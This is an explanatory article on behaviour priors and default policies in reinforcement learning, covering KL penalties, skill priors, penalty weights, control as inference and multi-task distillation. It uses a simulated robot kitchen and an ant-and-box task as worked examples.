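# Behaviour priors and default policies learned from offline data

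## What a default policy is and why agents are given one

In reinforcement learning, a default policy, also called a behaviour prior or reference policy, is a rule for choosing actions that a learning agent is encouraged to stay close to. The agent trains its own policy on the task at hand, and the training objective subtracts a penalty from its reward whenever that policy strays from the default. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that has to reach various places. It has to walk to all of them, so walking can serve as the default, and the agent only has to learn how to steer towards each new destination.

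Engineers give agents a default policy mostly because learning without one is slow and sometimes fails. The idea is much older than today's large models and is still in use. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *GSBR* (2026) are two recent papers on it.

### A robot arm in a kitchen

*Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated kitchen that several later papers reuse. A robot arm faces a microwave, a kettle, four burner knobs, a light switch and some cabinets. The *state* s is a list of 30 numbers giving the positions of the arm and the objects. An *action* a is a list of nine velocities, seven for the joints of the arm and two for the gripper. One attempt at a task lasts 280 steps, and at each step the arm's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of every action in the current state.

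The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action. One rule in the kitchen gives a reward of 1 if the state is within a small distance of a goal state (such as the kettle on the back burner) and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of all rewards over an attempt, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Gupta and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a reward of 1 that is 280 steps away adds about 0.25 to the return.

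The *value function* Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the open gripper is right beside the kettle's handle. If the agent closes the gripper, the kettle reaches its goal 20 steps later, and if the agent backs away first, the kettle reaches it 60 steps later. Counting just that one reward, Q is about 0.90 for closing and 0.74 for backing away. The gap comes entirely from the discount. With γ at 1, Q would be exactly 1 for both actions, and the agent could not use it to choose between them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with a five-cell corridor.

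An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy could take the highest-valued action in every state. In practice, it has to estimate them from the rewards it has received so far, and at the start it has received none.

### Why learning from scratch fails

In many tasks the reward is zero for almost every state and action. This is called *sparse reward*. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and its attempts end with a return of 0. An estimate of Q fitted to these returns is zero both for closing the gripper and for backing away, so the learning algorithm has no signal for improving the agent's behaviour.

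An arm that moves at random is unlikely to move the kettle. Even if each of the nine velocities had only three settings (back, still, forward), there would be 19,683 possible actions at every step, though this overstates the difficulty somewhat because many different movements will shift a kettle. The bigger problem is that random movements cancel out. A joint that goes one unit forward or back at random for 280 steps typically ends up about 17 units from where it began, while a joint that kept going one way would have covered 280. So the arm trembles near its starting pose and rarely touches anything. Murphy describes a related failing, "dithering", in agents that occasionally take a random action and keep changing course as a result.

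In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to handle objects using camera images and sparse rewards. In some settings, learning from scratch produced no working policy.

One could instead make the reward less sparse, for instance by rewarding the arm for every centimetre it brings the kettle closer to the burner. This has its own risks. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. Gupta and colleagues compared reward rules in the kitchen, starting from a policy that had already learned from human demonstrations, and the sparse rule worked much better than one that rewarded closeness to the goal. They attribute this to the sparse rule creating fewer situations where a mediocre policy scores better than any similar policy. The result comes from a single environment, but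 it gives designers a reason to keep the reward sparse and improve how the agent searches.

### Recorded behaviour and how to copy it

Singh and colleagues point out that a person faced with objects on a table grasps or stacks them without relearning how to move an arm and fingers. Learned default policies are meant to give agents the same head start, using recordings of earlier behaviour.

Such recordings are *offline data*, which are trajectories of states and actions fixed before the new task begins. Gupta and colleagues collected 400 kitchen sequences from people who steered the arm in virtual reality, moving four of the objects in turn in each sequence. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) turned kitchen demonstrations into benchmark datasets of differing difficulty. In the "complete" set, the robot performs all the desired steps in order. The "mixed" set is harder because no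 recording in it solves the whole task, so a learner has to combine parts of different sequences, for example opening a microwave in one and moving a kettle in another. Other datasets in the benchmark come from hand-written controllers and partly trained agents.

Offline data often lacks rewards, because nobody had the new task in mind when collecting it. This hardly matters for learning a default policy, which requires only states and actions.

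The simplest way to turn recordings into a policy is *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the right answer. It picks the policy that maximises the average of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s,a). Its weakness is that each action determines the next state, so a small error takes the arm to a position slightly off any recording, where the clone is less reliable and its next error is likely to be larger. As a rough illustration, a clone with a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step would get through 280 steps without leaving them about 6% of the time. Gupta and colleagues tested plain clones, told which goal to reach, on 17 kitchen tasks with four parts each. The clones completed 1.78 of the four parts on average and all four in 7.6% of attempts.

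That is a poor score for a finished policy, but the clone may still do well enough as a default. Suppose that from some starting pose half the people reached for the kettle and half for the microwave. A clone that doesn't know the goal splits its probability between the two, so it can't reliably carry out either task. But it puts almost no probability on movements that serve neither task. An agent that starts from the clone and has a reward to learn from only needs to find out which of the two tasks is rewarded.

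### Measuring the distance from a default

To charge an agent for straying, one needs a number for how far it has strayed. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an agent's policy π and a default π0 in state s it is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ],

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

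Suppose the gripper holds the kettle's handle and there are only two actions, lift and push. The default policy, learned from people who nearly always lifted at this point, gives lift a probability of 0.9 and push 0.1. An agent that chooses each action with probability 0.5 has a divergence from the default of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

| Agent's probability of lift | Agent's probability of push | KL divergence from the default |
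|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Always lifting incurs almost no penalty, though the default doesn't always lift either. Always pushing incurs a large one. A *penalty weight*, α, converts these figures into reward. At α = 0.1, an agent that always pushes in this state loses 0.23 in reward each time it gets there, which may well be worthwhile if pushing moves the kettle to its goal and earns 1.

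The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so swapping the 50–50 policy and the default in the formula gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. If the default had given pushing a probability of zero, any chance of pushing, however small, would have made the divergence infinite. The behaviours to which a distribution gives non-zero probability are its *support*, and a penalised agent can't leave the support of its default without incurring an infinite penalty.

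### Codes for whole movements

Many learned default policies work with *skills*, behaviours that last several time steps, such as lifting a kettle, rather than with the joint velocities at each step. This requires a compact way to represent each skill.

Ten steps of the kitchen arm's actions contain ninety numbers, most of which are predictable from the rest because arms move smoothly and people do a limited range of things with them. Two neural networks can therefore compress the actions. The *encoder* reads a stretch of recorded behaviour and outputs a short vector z, the *latent code*, which the *decoder* turns into actions. Training adjusts both networks together so that the decoder's actions match the recorded ones. Since z is too short to hold all ninety numbers, it comes to represent what distinguishes one movement from another. After training, the decoder can produce a movement from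 a code without the encoder.

Without a constraint, the encoder could scatter the codes widely, and a code picked from the gaps between them would decode to nonsense. Designers therefore add a KL term to the training loss, which keeps the encoder's output close to a simpler distribution. *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gets this distribution from a third network, which is trained to predict the code from only the first state of the recorded stretch. Once trained, this network estimates which movements usually begin from a given state.

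### What a default attaches to, and where it comes from

The simplest kind of default covers single actions. Galashov and colleagues use this kind, in which the default gives a probability to each action at every step and the agent is penalised for its policy's divergence from the default at that step. In a maze, the default might favour going forward, so the agent would receive a small penalty at each corner where it has to turn.

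A default can also cover skills. The agent then chooses a code z, the decoder runs it for several steps, and the default is a *skill prior* p(z|s), a learned distribution over skills given the current state. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) use this design in SPiRL, which they describe in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. In their example, once a robot holds a kettle's handle, it is better to try picking up the kettle than sweeping.

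Singh and colleagues build the default into the agent's action space instead. They train a network on successful attempts at earlier tasks to turn the state and a random code into an action. The agent for the new task outputs only codes. Even an untrained agent that picks codes at random will tend to make the robot arm reach for objects, because most codes produce those actions in that state. This stretches the definition of a default policy, since no penalty is involved, but it serves the same purpose. The mapping is also invertible, so every action has a code that produces it. The agent can therefore still do anything the arm can do in principle, although unusual actions are harder to find by chance.

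A default policy can be learned from a fixed dataset or during reinforcement learning. Singh, Pertsch and Ajay and their respective colleagues all use fixed datasets. *Distral* (2017) uses reinforcement learning, training a separate policy for each of several tasks while distilling them into one shared policy, which learns to imitate them all and so approximates their average. Each task policy has to stay close to the shared one while it learns. Galashov and colleagues likewise train the default alongside the agent, on the agent's own behaviour.

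A default policy cloned from people contains whatever those people did, including fidgeting and detours that never earned reward, while one distilled from another policy contains what reward has already strengthened in that policy. The distinction isn't always clear, since a fixed dataset may consist of recordings of agents trained by reinforcement. It still matters when comparing default policies with *shards*, because shard theory defines shards as influences on decisions that are formed by past reinforcement and activated by context. On the face of it, a default that favours lifting whenever the gripper holds a handle looks a lot like a shard.

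A default policy may keep biasing an agent's decisions in the states where it applies, even after the agent has learned its task. Or it may only shorten the search, in which case the agent would have reached the same policy without it, given enough attempts. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) claim both roles for it in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, writing that the prior "guides the learning process and shapes the final solution". Ajay and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the benefit comes only from a shorter search, because their agents learn better with skills drawn from the data even when they learn from recordings alone and do no exploring.

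## How the KL penalty weighs the default against reward

Written out, the objective of an agent with a default policy (return minus penalties) is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − α · KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where t counts time steps and E stands for the average over the attempts that the policy π produces. Galashov and colleagues train their agents on this objective, and Tirumala and colleagues use it without α. Dropping α loses nothing in principle, because multiplying every reward by 10 changes the best policy in the same way as dividing α by 10. A penalty weight therefore means little until one knows the size of the rewards.

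### The best policy for one decision

Suppose the agent has to make a single decision in state s and already knows Q(s,a) for every action. It needs the policy that maximises

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − α · KL(π ‖ π0).

One can find it without calculus. Multiply each default probability by exp(Q(s,a)/α), and let Z be the sum of the results over all actions. Dividing by Z turns them into probabilities again:

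π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z.

Solving this equation for Q and putting the result back into the objective gives

α · log Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof. The rearrangement also shows that any other policy scores below π* by α times its divergence from π*.

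Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

α · log π*(a|s) = α · log π0(a|s) + Q(s,a) − α · log Z.

The last term is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The rest of the expression gives each action a score, which is the sum of one part from the default and one part from the value. A high value can therefore make up for a low default probability, and vice versa. The penalty weight α determines how much extra value is needed to offset a lower default probability.

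### The value gap needed to override a default

For two actions a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(a|s) / π*(b|s) = [π0(a|s) / π0(b|s)] · exp( (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / α ).

Let a be the action that the default favours. The two actions become equally likely when b is worth more than a by

α · ln( π0(a|s) / π0(b|s) ).

This is the value gap b needs to override the default. In the earlier kettle example, the default gives lifting a probability of 0.9 and pushing 0.1. Suppose lifting has a value of 1.0 and pushing 1.5, so pushing is ahead by 0.5. The logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.20, so the gap needed is about 2.20 times α.

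| α | Value gap needed | Probability of lifting | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.39 | 88% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 77% | 1.12 |
| 0.23 | 0.51 | 51% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 6% | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04% | 1.50 |

At α = 0.5, the agent lifts the kettle 77% of the time, even though pushing earns 50% more reward and the agent's reward estimates reflect this. Always pushing would incur a penalty of 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, leaving a net reward of 0.35. Following the default incurs no penalty and earns 1.05. The best policy pushes a little more often than the default and nets 1.08. At α = 0.1, always pushing nets 1.27, while the best policy still lifts 6% of the time and nets 1.28.

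The gap grows slowly as the default becomes more lopsided, by 2.30α for each tenfold increase in the ratio. At α = 0.1, a default that favours lifting by a million to one requires a gap of 1.38, about six times the gap for nine to one. So if α is small compared with the rewards at stake, the difference between a moderately lopsided default and an extremely lopsided one matters less than their probabilities suggest.

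If two actions have the same value, the exponential in the ratio is 1, so their relative probabilities are the same as under the default. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out this property in language model training, where many different answers can be equally correct. If the original model gives one correct answer five times as often as another, the best penalised policy does too. The same holds for a robot with two equally good ways to reach a handle.

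### Zero probabilities and uniform defaults

An action outside the default's support has an infinite penalty, so no gap in value is large enough to justify it. Todorov built this into the definition of control in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, where an agent acts by rescaling the uncontrolled system's transition probabilities, so a transition with zero probability stays impossible.

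Neural network defaults rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. Many of them describe a continuous action, such as a joint velocity, by a bell curve, which falls quickly away from its centre but never reaches zero. A velocity k standard deviations from the centre must have a value α · k²/2 higher than the central velocity to offset its lower probability density under the default. This gap is 2α at two standard deviations and 50α at ten. With α = 0.1, the gap at ten standard deviations is 5, so if the only reward available is a single reward of 1, the agent will practically never choose that velocity, even though it is within the default's support.

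A uniform default, by contrast, gives every action the same probability. The policy's divergence from it is log|A| − H(π), where |A| is the number of actions and H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s) is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of its randomness. Since log|A| is constant, penalising the divergence amounts to rewarding entropy, as in ordinary *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning. The best policy is then proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). In the kettle example with α = 0.5, an agent with a uniform default would lift 27% of the time, compared with 77% for one with the learned default.

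Galashov and colleagues consider a uniform default hard to justify when there are many possible actions. The trembling kitchen arm is an example of this problem.

One can also split the penalty for a learned default into two parts:

−α · KL(π ‖ π0) = α · H(π) + α · Σ π(a|s) · log π0(a|s).

The first part is the usual entropy bonus. The second is equivalent to an extra reward of α · log π0(a|s) for taking action a. At α = 0.5, this reward is −0.05 for lifting the kettle and −1.15 for pushing it. Levine (2018) notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that one can always move a non-uniform default into the reward function. So nobody could tell from the finished policy alone whether the agent had a default cloned from people who lifted kettles or a reward function that penalized pushing them.

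### Penalties further down the line

Most tasks take many decisions, and a choice now affects which penalties the agent will incur later. The formula for π* still holds, but Q has to include those later penalties. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives the two equations that define the best values:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ V*(s′) ],

V*(s) = α · log Σ π0(a|s) · exp(Q*(s,a)/α).

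Here s′ is the next state, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, after subtracting the penalties. It corresponds to α · log Z in the single-decision case. V*(s) is close to the value of the best action when α is very small, and close to the average value under the default when α is very large. In the kettle example, these limits are 1.5 and 1.05.

In these equations, Q*(s,a) includes everything after the current step but leaves out the current step's penalty, which enters when the agent compares its actions. An algorithm can subtract the penalty from the reward at each step and learn values from the result, as Galashov and colleagues do. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses the same adjusted reward to prove that alternately estimating Q and improving the policy converges to the best penalised policy when the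 number of actions is finite.

The later penalties can reverse a decision. Suppose that pushing the kettle earns 1.5 only if the agent then makes five more moves correctly, that any mistake ends the attempt with nothing, and that the default gives each correct move a probability of 0.1. At α = 0.1, the penalty for each of these moves is about 0.23, ignoring the discount. This reduces the value of pushing from 1.5 to about 0.35, below the 1.0 for lifting. If the default instead gave each correct move a probability of 0.9, the value would be about 1.45. So the agent may avoid pushing even if the default gives pushing and lifting equal probability, because pushing leads to states where the agent would have to keep departing from the default.

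Todorov's reason for introducing the KL cost had more to do with computation than with learned habits. Finding the best values normally involves picking the maximum over actions in every state, which makes the equations nonlinear. If each action leads to one definite next state and there is no discount, writing z(s) for exp(V*(s)/α) turns the two equations above into

z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/α) · z(s′).

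This equation is linear in z, so standard matrix methods can solve it. In Todorov's tests on grid mazes, a learning rule based on it found the values faster than standard Q-learning on a larger maze and equally fast on a small one.

### Control as probabilistic inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the *prior* probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales to get the *posterior*. Here the default is the prior, exp(Q(s,a)/α) is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. In the kettle example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of lifting. At α = 0.5, the values favour pushing by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7, so the posterior odds are 3.3 to 1 for lifting. At α = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, which outweighs the prior and makes the posterior odds about 16 to 1 for pushing.

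Levine's tutorial defines the evidence using an imaginary yes-or-no variable at every time step, which records whether the step was "optimal" and is yes with probability exp(r/α). (Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them.) One then supposes that the answer was yes at every step and works out which actions probably led to it. This evidence is hypothetical, since the agent hasn't observed any such success, but supposing it lets one use statistical tools to find good actions.

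This is exact if every action has a predictable outcome. When chance is involved, the posterior is too optimistic, because supposing that everything went well also means supposing that the agent was lucky. Take a gamble that pays 1.5 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.015. But its value under the exact posterior is α · log(0.01 · exp(1.5/α) + 0.99), which at α = 0.1 is about 1.04, slightly more than the value of a guaranteed 1.0. Levine fixes this by holding the outcome probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change. This gives an approximate, or *variational*, posterior, whose equations are the ones above with the ordinary average E[V*(s′)].

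The risk-seeking version is also harder to learn. Liu points out that the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the task length divided by α, whereas the variational version needs only polynomially many.

Several fields arrived at these formulas separately. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces them to control theory in the mid-2000s, where Todorov and Hilbert Kappen reached related results independently. The maximum-entropy work came from attempts to explain recorded behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled drivers' route choices and inferred their destinations from the first part of a trip. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the approach to settings where information arrives step by step.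 Levine's tutorial then brought this work together for researchers who train neural networks. Dymetman adds that people who fine-tune language models, with the original model as the default, largely rediscovered the same results.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's Bayesian framing for not adequately addressing the fact that a reinforcement learner has to control a system it doesn't yet know. The "posterior" above treats Q as known. It doesn't represent the agent's uncertainty about Q, so it can't direct the agent towards actions worth trying for the information they would bring. The name "prior" can also mislead. A default policy is a starting point for behaviour, and a large amount of data about the task doesn't reduce its influence as it would that of an ordinary prior belief. Only a change in α or in the size of the rewards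 does that.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The simplest method is to fix α before training. The designer then has to guess how large the value gaps in the task will be, because an α that keeps the agent stuck to its default when rewards are small will barely restrain it when they are large. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes this difficulty for maximum-entropy learning, where the policy's randomness can vary unpredictably between tasks and during training as the policy improves.

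Its solution is to choose the amount of randomness and let the algorithm find the α that produces it. The version for a learned default sets a *target divergence* δ and looks for the policy with the highest return whose average KL divergence from the default is at most δ. The usual method for such problems attaches a multiplier, called a *dual variable*, to the constraint, and this multiplier turns out to be α. During training the algorithm repeatedly makes the adjustment

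α ← α + λ · (KL(π ‖ π0) − δ),

with a small step size λ, and keeps α from going below zero. If the agent strays too far from the default, α rises and pulls it back. If the agent stays closer than it needs to, α falls. Pertsch and colleagues use a target of this kind in SPiRL.

In the kettle example, a target of δ = 1 leads to α ≈ 0.17, and the agent lifts 31% of the time. If all the values were ten times larger, α would settle at about 1.7 and the agent would still lift 31% of the time. One target can therefore serve for tasks with rewards of different sizes, but it also means that scaling up the rewards no longer weakens the default. Always pushing has a divergence of 2.30 from this default, so a target of δ = 3 would be too large. The constraint would never bind, and α would drop to zero.

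A single α usually covers all states, and the KL target applies to the average across them. The agent can then depart sharply from the default in the few states where doing so matters a lot and follow the default elsewhere.

Other designs vary α by a rule. Estimates of Q are poor early in training, which is a reason to rely on the default, and improve later, which is a reason to let α decay. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) ties α directly to the quality of the estimates. Its agent trains two networks to estimate Q and sets α in each state in proportion to how much they disagree. On 18 simulated control tasks with a uniform default, this cut the divergence between policies from separate training runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variation in their returns.

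The rule has a weakness in tasks like the kitchen. Before the agent has found any reward, both networks may predict zero value everywhere, which makes α small when guidance would be most useful. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge this problem with sparse rewards and set a minimum for α.

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) also sets a minimum α for an agent that steers a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. It tunes α to a target entropy but never lets it go below 0.018. At that minimum, if the default favoured one action over another by nine to one, the less favoured action would need a value about 0.04 higher to become equally likely.

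### Where learning ends under a fixed penalty

As long as α stays fixed, more training doesn't remove the default's influence, because the KL penalty is part of the training objective and changes which policy is optimal. In the kettle example with α = 0.5, an agent that learns the values perfectly will still lift 77% of the time and get an average reward of 1.12, although always pushing would give 1.5.

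The KL penalty can reduce the return by at most α · ln(1/π0(b|s)), where b is the most valuable action. A policy that always takes b has a net score of Q(s,b) − α · ln(1/π0(b|s)). The best penalised policy has at least that net score, and its average value is no lower than its net score. For the kettle, the limit is 1.15 at α = 0.5 and 0.23 at α = 0.1, while the actual losses are 0.38 and 0.03. The limit goes to zero as α does, unless π0(b|s) is zero, in which case the loss remains however small α is.

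The losses can accumulate over a long task. For a uniform default, Liu gives an upper limit of α · H · log|A| on the total loss, where H is now the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ). With the kitchen's γ of 0.995, H is 200. Even with two actions and α = 0.01, the limit is 1.4, which is more than the single reward of 1 that the agent may be working for. This is the worst case, and most tasks will lose much less, but an α that looks negligible at one step may still matter over 280 steps.

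Todorov demonstrated the limit with shortest paths through a maze, using a random walk as the default and a fixed cost for every step outside the goal. Raising this cost has the same effect as lowering α. With a step cost of 1, the computed distances were too long but almost perfectly proportional to the true ones. With a step cost of 50, they matched the true distances exactly after rounding down. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) found that a penalised planner also came close to the lowest possible cost in a seven-level decision tree. However, their default was uniform, so it didn't favour any particular wrong turn.

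The default can still influence the agent's behaviour as the loss of return approaches zero. In a single decision between two equally valuable actions, the ratio of their probabilities equals the default's ratio for every positive α, however small. This doesn't reduce the agent's return, so measuring the return wouldn't reveal it.

Making α small also gives up one of the penalty's advantages, which is that the learner needs fewer samples to reach high accuracy. Liu calculated how many samples of a task a learner needs to get within ε of the best penalised return. If ε is smaller than α, halving ε doubles the number of samples, whereas without a penalty it quadruples it. But if the learner uses the penalty only to reach the best unpenalised return, α has to be so small that the advantage disappears. These results assume that the learner can sample any action in any state at will. A real agent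 learns from its own attempts, and if the default makes an action rare, the agent may not try it often enough to learn its value. The bias can then persist after the penalty is gone, though experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

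## Default policies that are not told the goal

The calculations so far treated the default as fixed. Engineers can also train it alongside the agent on the same objective. The agent's policy π changes to raise the return minus the penalties, and the default π0 changes to lower the penalties. If both receive the same input, the default can minimise the penalties by copying the agent's policy exactly, because the divergence is then zero in every state. With no penalty, the default has no influence and the agent maximises its return alone.

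*Distral* works through this case for a single task and compares it to *trust-region* methods, which keep each new version of a policy close to the previous one. These methods limit how fast the policy changes but not which policy it eventually reaches. Galashov and colleagues tested a similar method on a simulated four-legged walker that had to run to a target. They penalised its policy for departing from an older copy of itself, which they refreshed every 100 steps. The walker learned faster than one with only an entropy bonus, but more slowly than one whose default policy was not given the target's position.

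Withholding part of the input from the default policy is called *information asymmetry*. A default that doesn't receive the goal can't copy a policy that depends on it, so it must use the same distribution of actions for every goal the agent might have.

### One default for several tasks

*Distral* was designed for agents that learn several tasks at once. Training one network on all the tasks often makes learning worse, even though it should help if they have something in common. The updates for different tasks interfere, or one task dominates. *Distral* instead uses a separate policy for each task, and these policies share behaviour through the default policy, which receives the state but not the task. On a variety of tasks in a first-person 3D environment, *Distral* learned faster and reached better final performance than a standard algorithm trained on all the tasks.

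Even with several tasks, the default policy can collapse onto one of them. Suppose the kitchen robot learns to open the microwave before its kettle policy has received any reward. The default moves towards the microwave policy. The kettle policy has no reward to make it deviate from the default, so it follows it, and the robot may end up opening the microwave in both tasks.

*Distral* guards against this with an extra entropy bonus, whose weight we can call η. The best policy for a task is then proportional to

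π0(a|s)^(α/(α+η)) · exp( Q(s,a)/(α+η) ).

The exponent on π0 is below 1, which flattens the default policy. If η equals α, a nine-to-one preference in the default policy becomes three to one.

### The best default is a mixture

Suppose that each task w occurs with probability p(w), and that the tasks differ only in their rewards. Let x be the history of an attempt, meaning all its states and actions so far, and hold the task policies π_w(a|x) fixed. The default enters the objective only through log π0(a|x). So for every history x, the best default maximises

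Σ_w p(w) · d_w(x) · Σ_a π_w(a|x) · log π0(a|x),

where d_w(x) is the probability that the policy for task w produces that history. By Bayes' rule, p(w) · d_w(x) is proportional to p(w|x), the probability that the task is w given the history. Writing m(a|x) for Σ_w p(w|x) · π_w(a|x), the quantity to maximise is therefore proportional to

Σ_a m(a|x) · log π0(a|x) = −H(m) − KL(m ‖ π0).

The entropy H(m) doesn't depend on the default, and the divergence is smallest when π0 equals m. The best default is thus

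π0*(a|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) · π_w(a|x).

Tirumala and colleagues give this formula and point out that following this default amounts to picking a task at random and carrying it out. The physics is the same in every task, so it cancels out of p(w|x), leaving p(w) times the probability that the policy for w would have chosen the actions taken so far.

Suppose the kettle and the microwave are equally likely goals. At each step, the kettle policy moves the arm left with probability 0.95, and the microwave policy with probability 0.05. At the start, the best default moves left half the time, and the kettle policy's divergence from it is 0.49. If the arm goes left, the probability that the kettle is the goal rises to 0.95, and the default's probability of going left again rises to 0.905. The kettle policy's divergence then falls to 0.014. The policy therefore diverges from the default mainly when it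 commits to a goal, and very little as it continues towards it.

*Distral* calls the default the "centroid" of the task policies, and *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) calls it more or less their union. Both descriptions fit the formula, because the default's probabilities are averages and its support includes everything that any of the task policies might do. An action that only one of ten equally likely tasks requires still gets a tenth of the probability it has in that task's policy. The policy for a task diverges from the best default by at most ln(1/p(w|x)), which is 2.30 here.

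The default policy matches the task policies where they agree and spreads its probability among them where they disagree, so it can include behaviour that only some of the tasks share. The task policies also adapt to the default. If a robot can reach the kettle equally well by two routes, and one of them also leads to the microwave, the objective favours the shared route. Galashov and colleagues note that the objective favours similar behaviour in situations that look the same to the default, without favouring any particular behaviour in advance.

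### The penalty as a price on information

The hidden input can be something other than the task. Galashov and colleagues divide the history into a part xᴰ that the default receives and a part xᴳ that only the agent receives. The best default is then the agent's average behaviour across all situations with the same xᴰ.

This gives the penalty a second meaning. Let π(a|xᴰ) be that average behaviour. Adding and subtracting its logarithm inside the divergence gives

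E[ KL( π(·|xᴰ,xᴳ) ‖ π0(·|xᴰ) ) ] = I(a; xᴳ | xᴰ) + E[ KL( π(·|xᴰ) ‖ π0(·|xᴰ) ) ].

The first term on the right is the *mutual information* between the action and the hidden input, which measures how much an observer who already has xᴰ would learn about xᴳ from the agent's action. The second measures how far the default is from the best one. It can't be negative, so the penalty is at least α times the mutual information. Galashov et al. and Tirumala et al. both use this bound to link their method to the *information bottleneck*, which penalizes an agent for every bit of information it uses. Here the agent is penalized for letting the hidden input influence its actions.

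The total divergence penalty can be small. Suppose the default receives everything, including the full history, except which of K equally likely goals applies. The actions in an entire attempt then carry at most ln K of information about the goal, so with the best default, the expected divergence summed over all steps is also at most ln K. For two goals this is 0.69, whether the attempt lasts 10 steps or 280. If the policies and the default are jointly optimal, the penalty lowers the average return by at most α · ln K, whereas the worst-case loss under a uniform default grows with the length of the task. The ln K limit no longer holds if the default lacks memory, or if the goal keeps changing during an attempt, because each new goal adds information.

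### Training the agent and the default together

The algorithm in Tirumala and colleagues stores the agent's experience in a memory called a *replay buffer*. It repeatedly draws short stretches of this experience and uses them to update three networks:

1. The *critic*, which estimates Q, moves towards the rewards that followed each action, minus the penalties at later steps.
2. The *actor*, which is the agent's policy, moves towards actions with a higher estimated Q, minus α times its current divergence from the default. It also receives a small entropy bonus.
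3. The default moves to reduce the divergence of the actor's policy from it, using only the input it is allowed.

The last step is *distillation*, which is supervised learning with another network's output as the target. This step doesn't require calculating p(w|x). The same visible input appears with many goals, so the network that best fits the examples outputs the mixture, or comes as close to it as it can. The algorithm also keeps slightly outdated copies of all three networks, which makes training more stable.

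These defaults are distilled from policies trained on reward, rather than learned from a reward-free dataset. At each state stored in the replay buffer, the default learns to match what the current policy would do there, not the action that was recorded.

A default can help even when it starts out with no more skill than the agent. Tirumala and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard attempts. For example, a walker sometimes starts close to its target and reaches it early in training. The default learns the walking movements from these successes and then steers the agent towards them when the target is further away.

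### An ant, a box and two targets

Tirumala and colleagues tested how the choice of hidden input affects learning. Their agent was a simulated "ant" with four legs and eight actuators, in a square arena measuring 3 by 3 units. Each attempt began with the ant, a box and two targets in random positions. The ant had to push the box to one target and go to the other itself. It earned a reward of 10 for each subtask and another 50 for completing both, for a total of 70. Each attempt lasted at most 400 steps.

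The agent's policy received the positions of the box and the targets, which target was which, and the ant's *proprioception*, the state of its own body, including the positions and velocities of its joints. The default policies received different parts of this information. The learning curves show averages over five training runs with different random seeds, using the best settings found for each design.

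Most agents on this task tended to learn to walk to their own target for a reward of 10 and never discover the reward for moving the box. A suitable default policy made this less likely, and agents learned fastest with the default that received proprioception and the position of the box. Defaults with partial information also did better than one with full information on the other tasks in this comparison.

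To find out what the defaults had learned, the researchers let some of them control the ant on their own, without the agent's policy:

| Input to the default | What the ant did under the default alone |
|---|---|
| Proprioception only | Roamed around the arena without a direction |
| Proprioception and the box's position | Went to the box and pushed it around |
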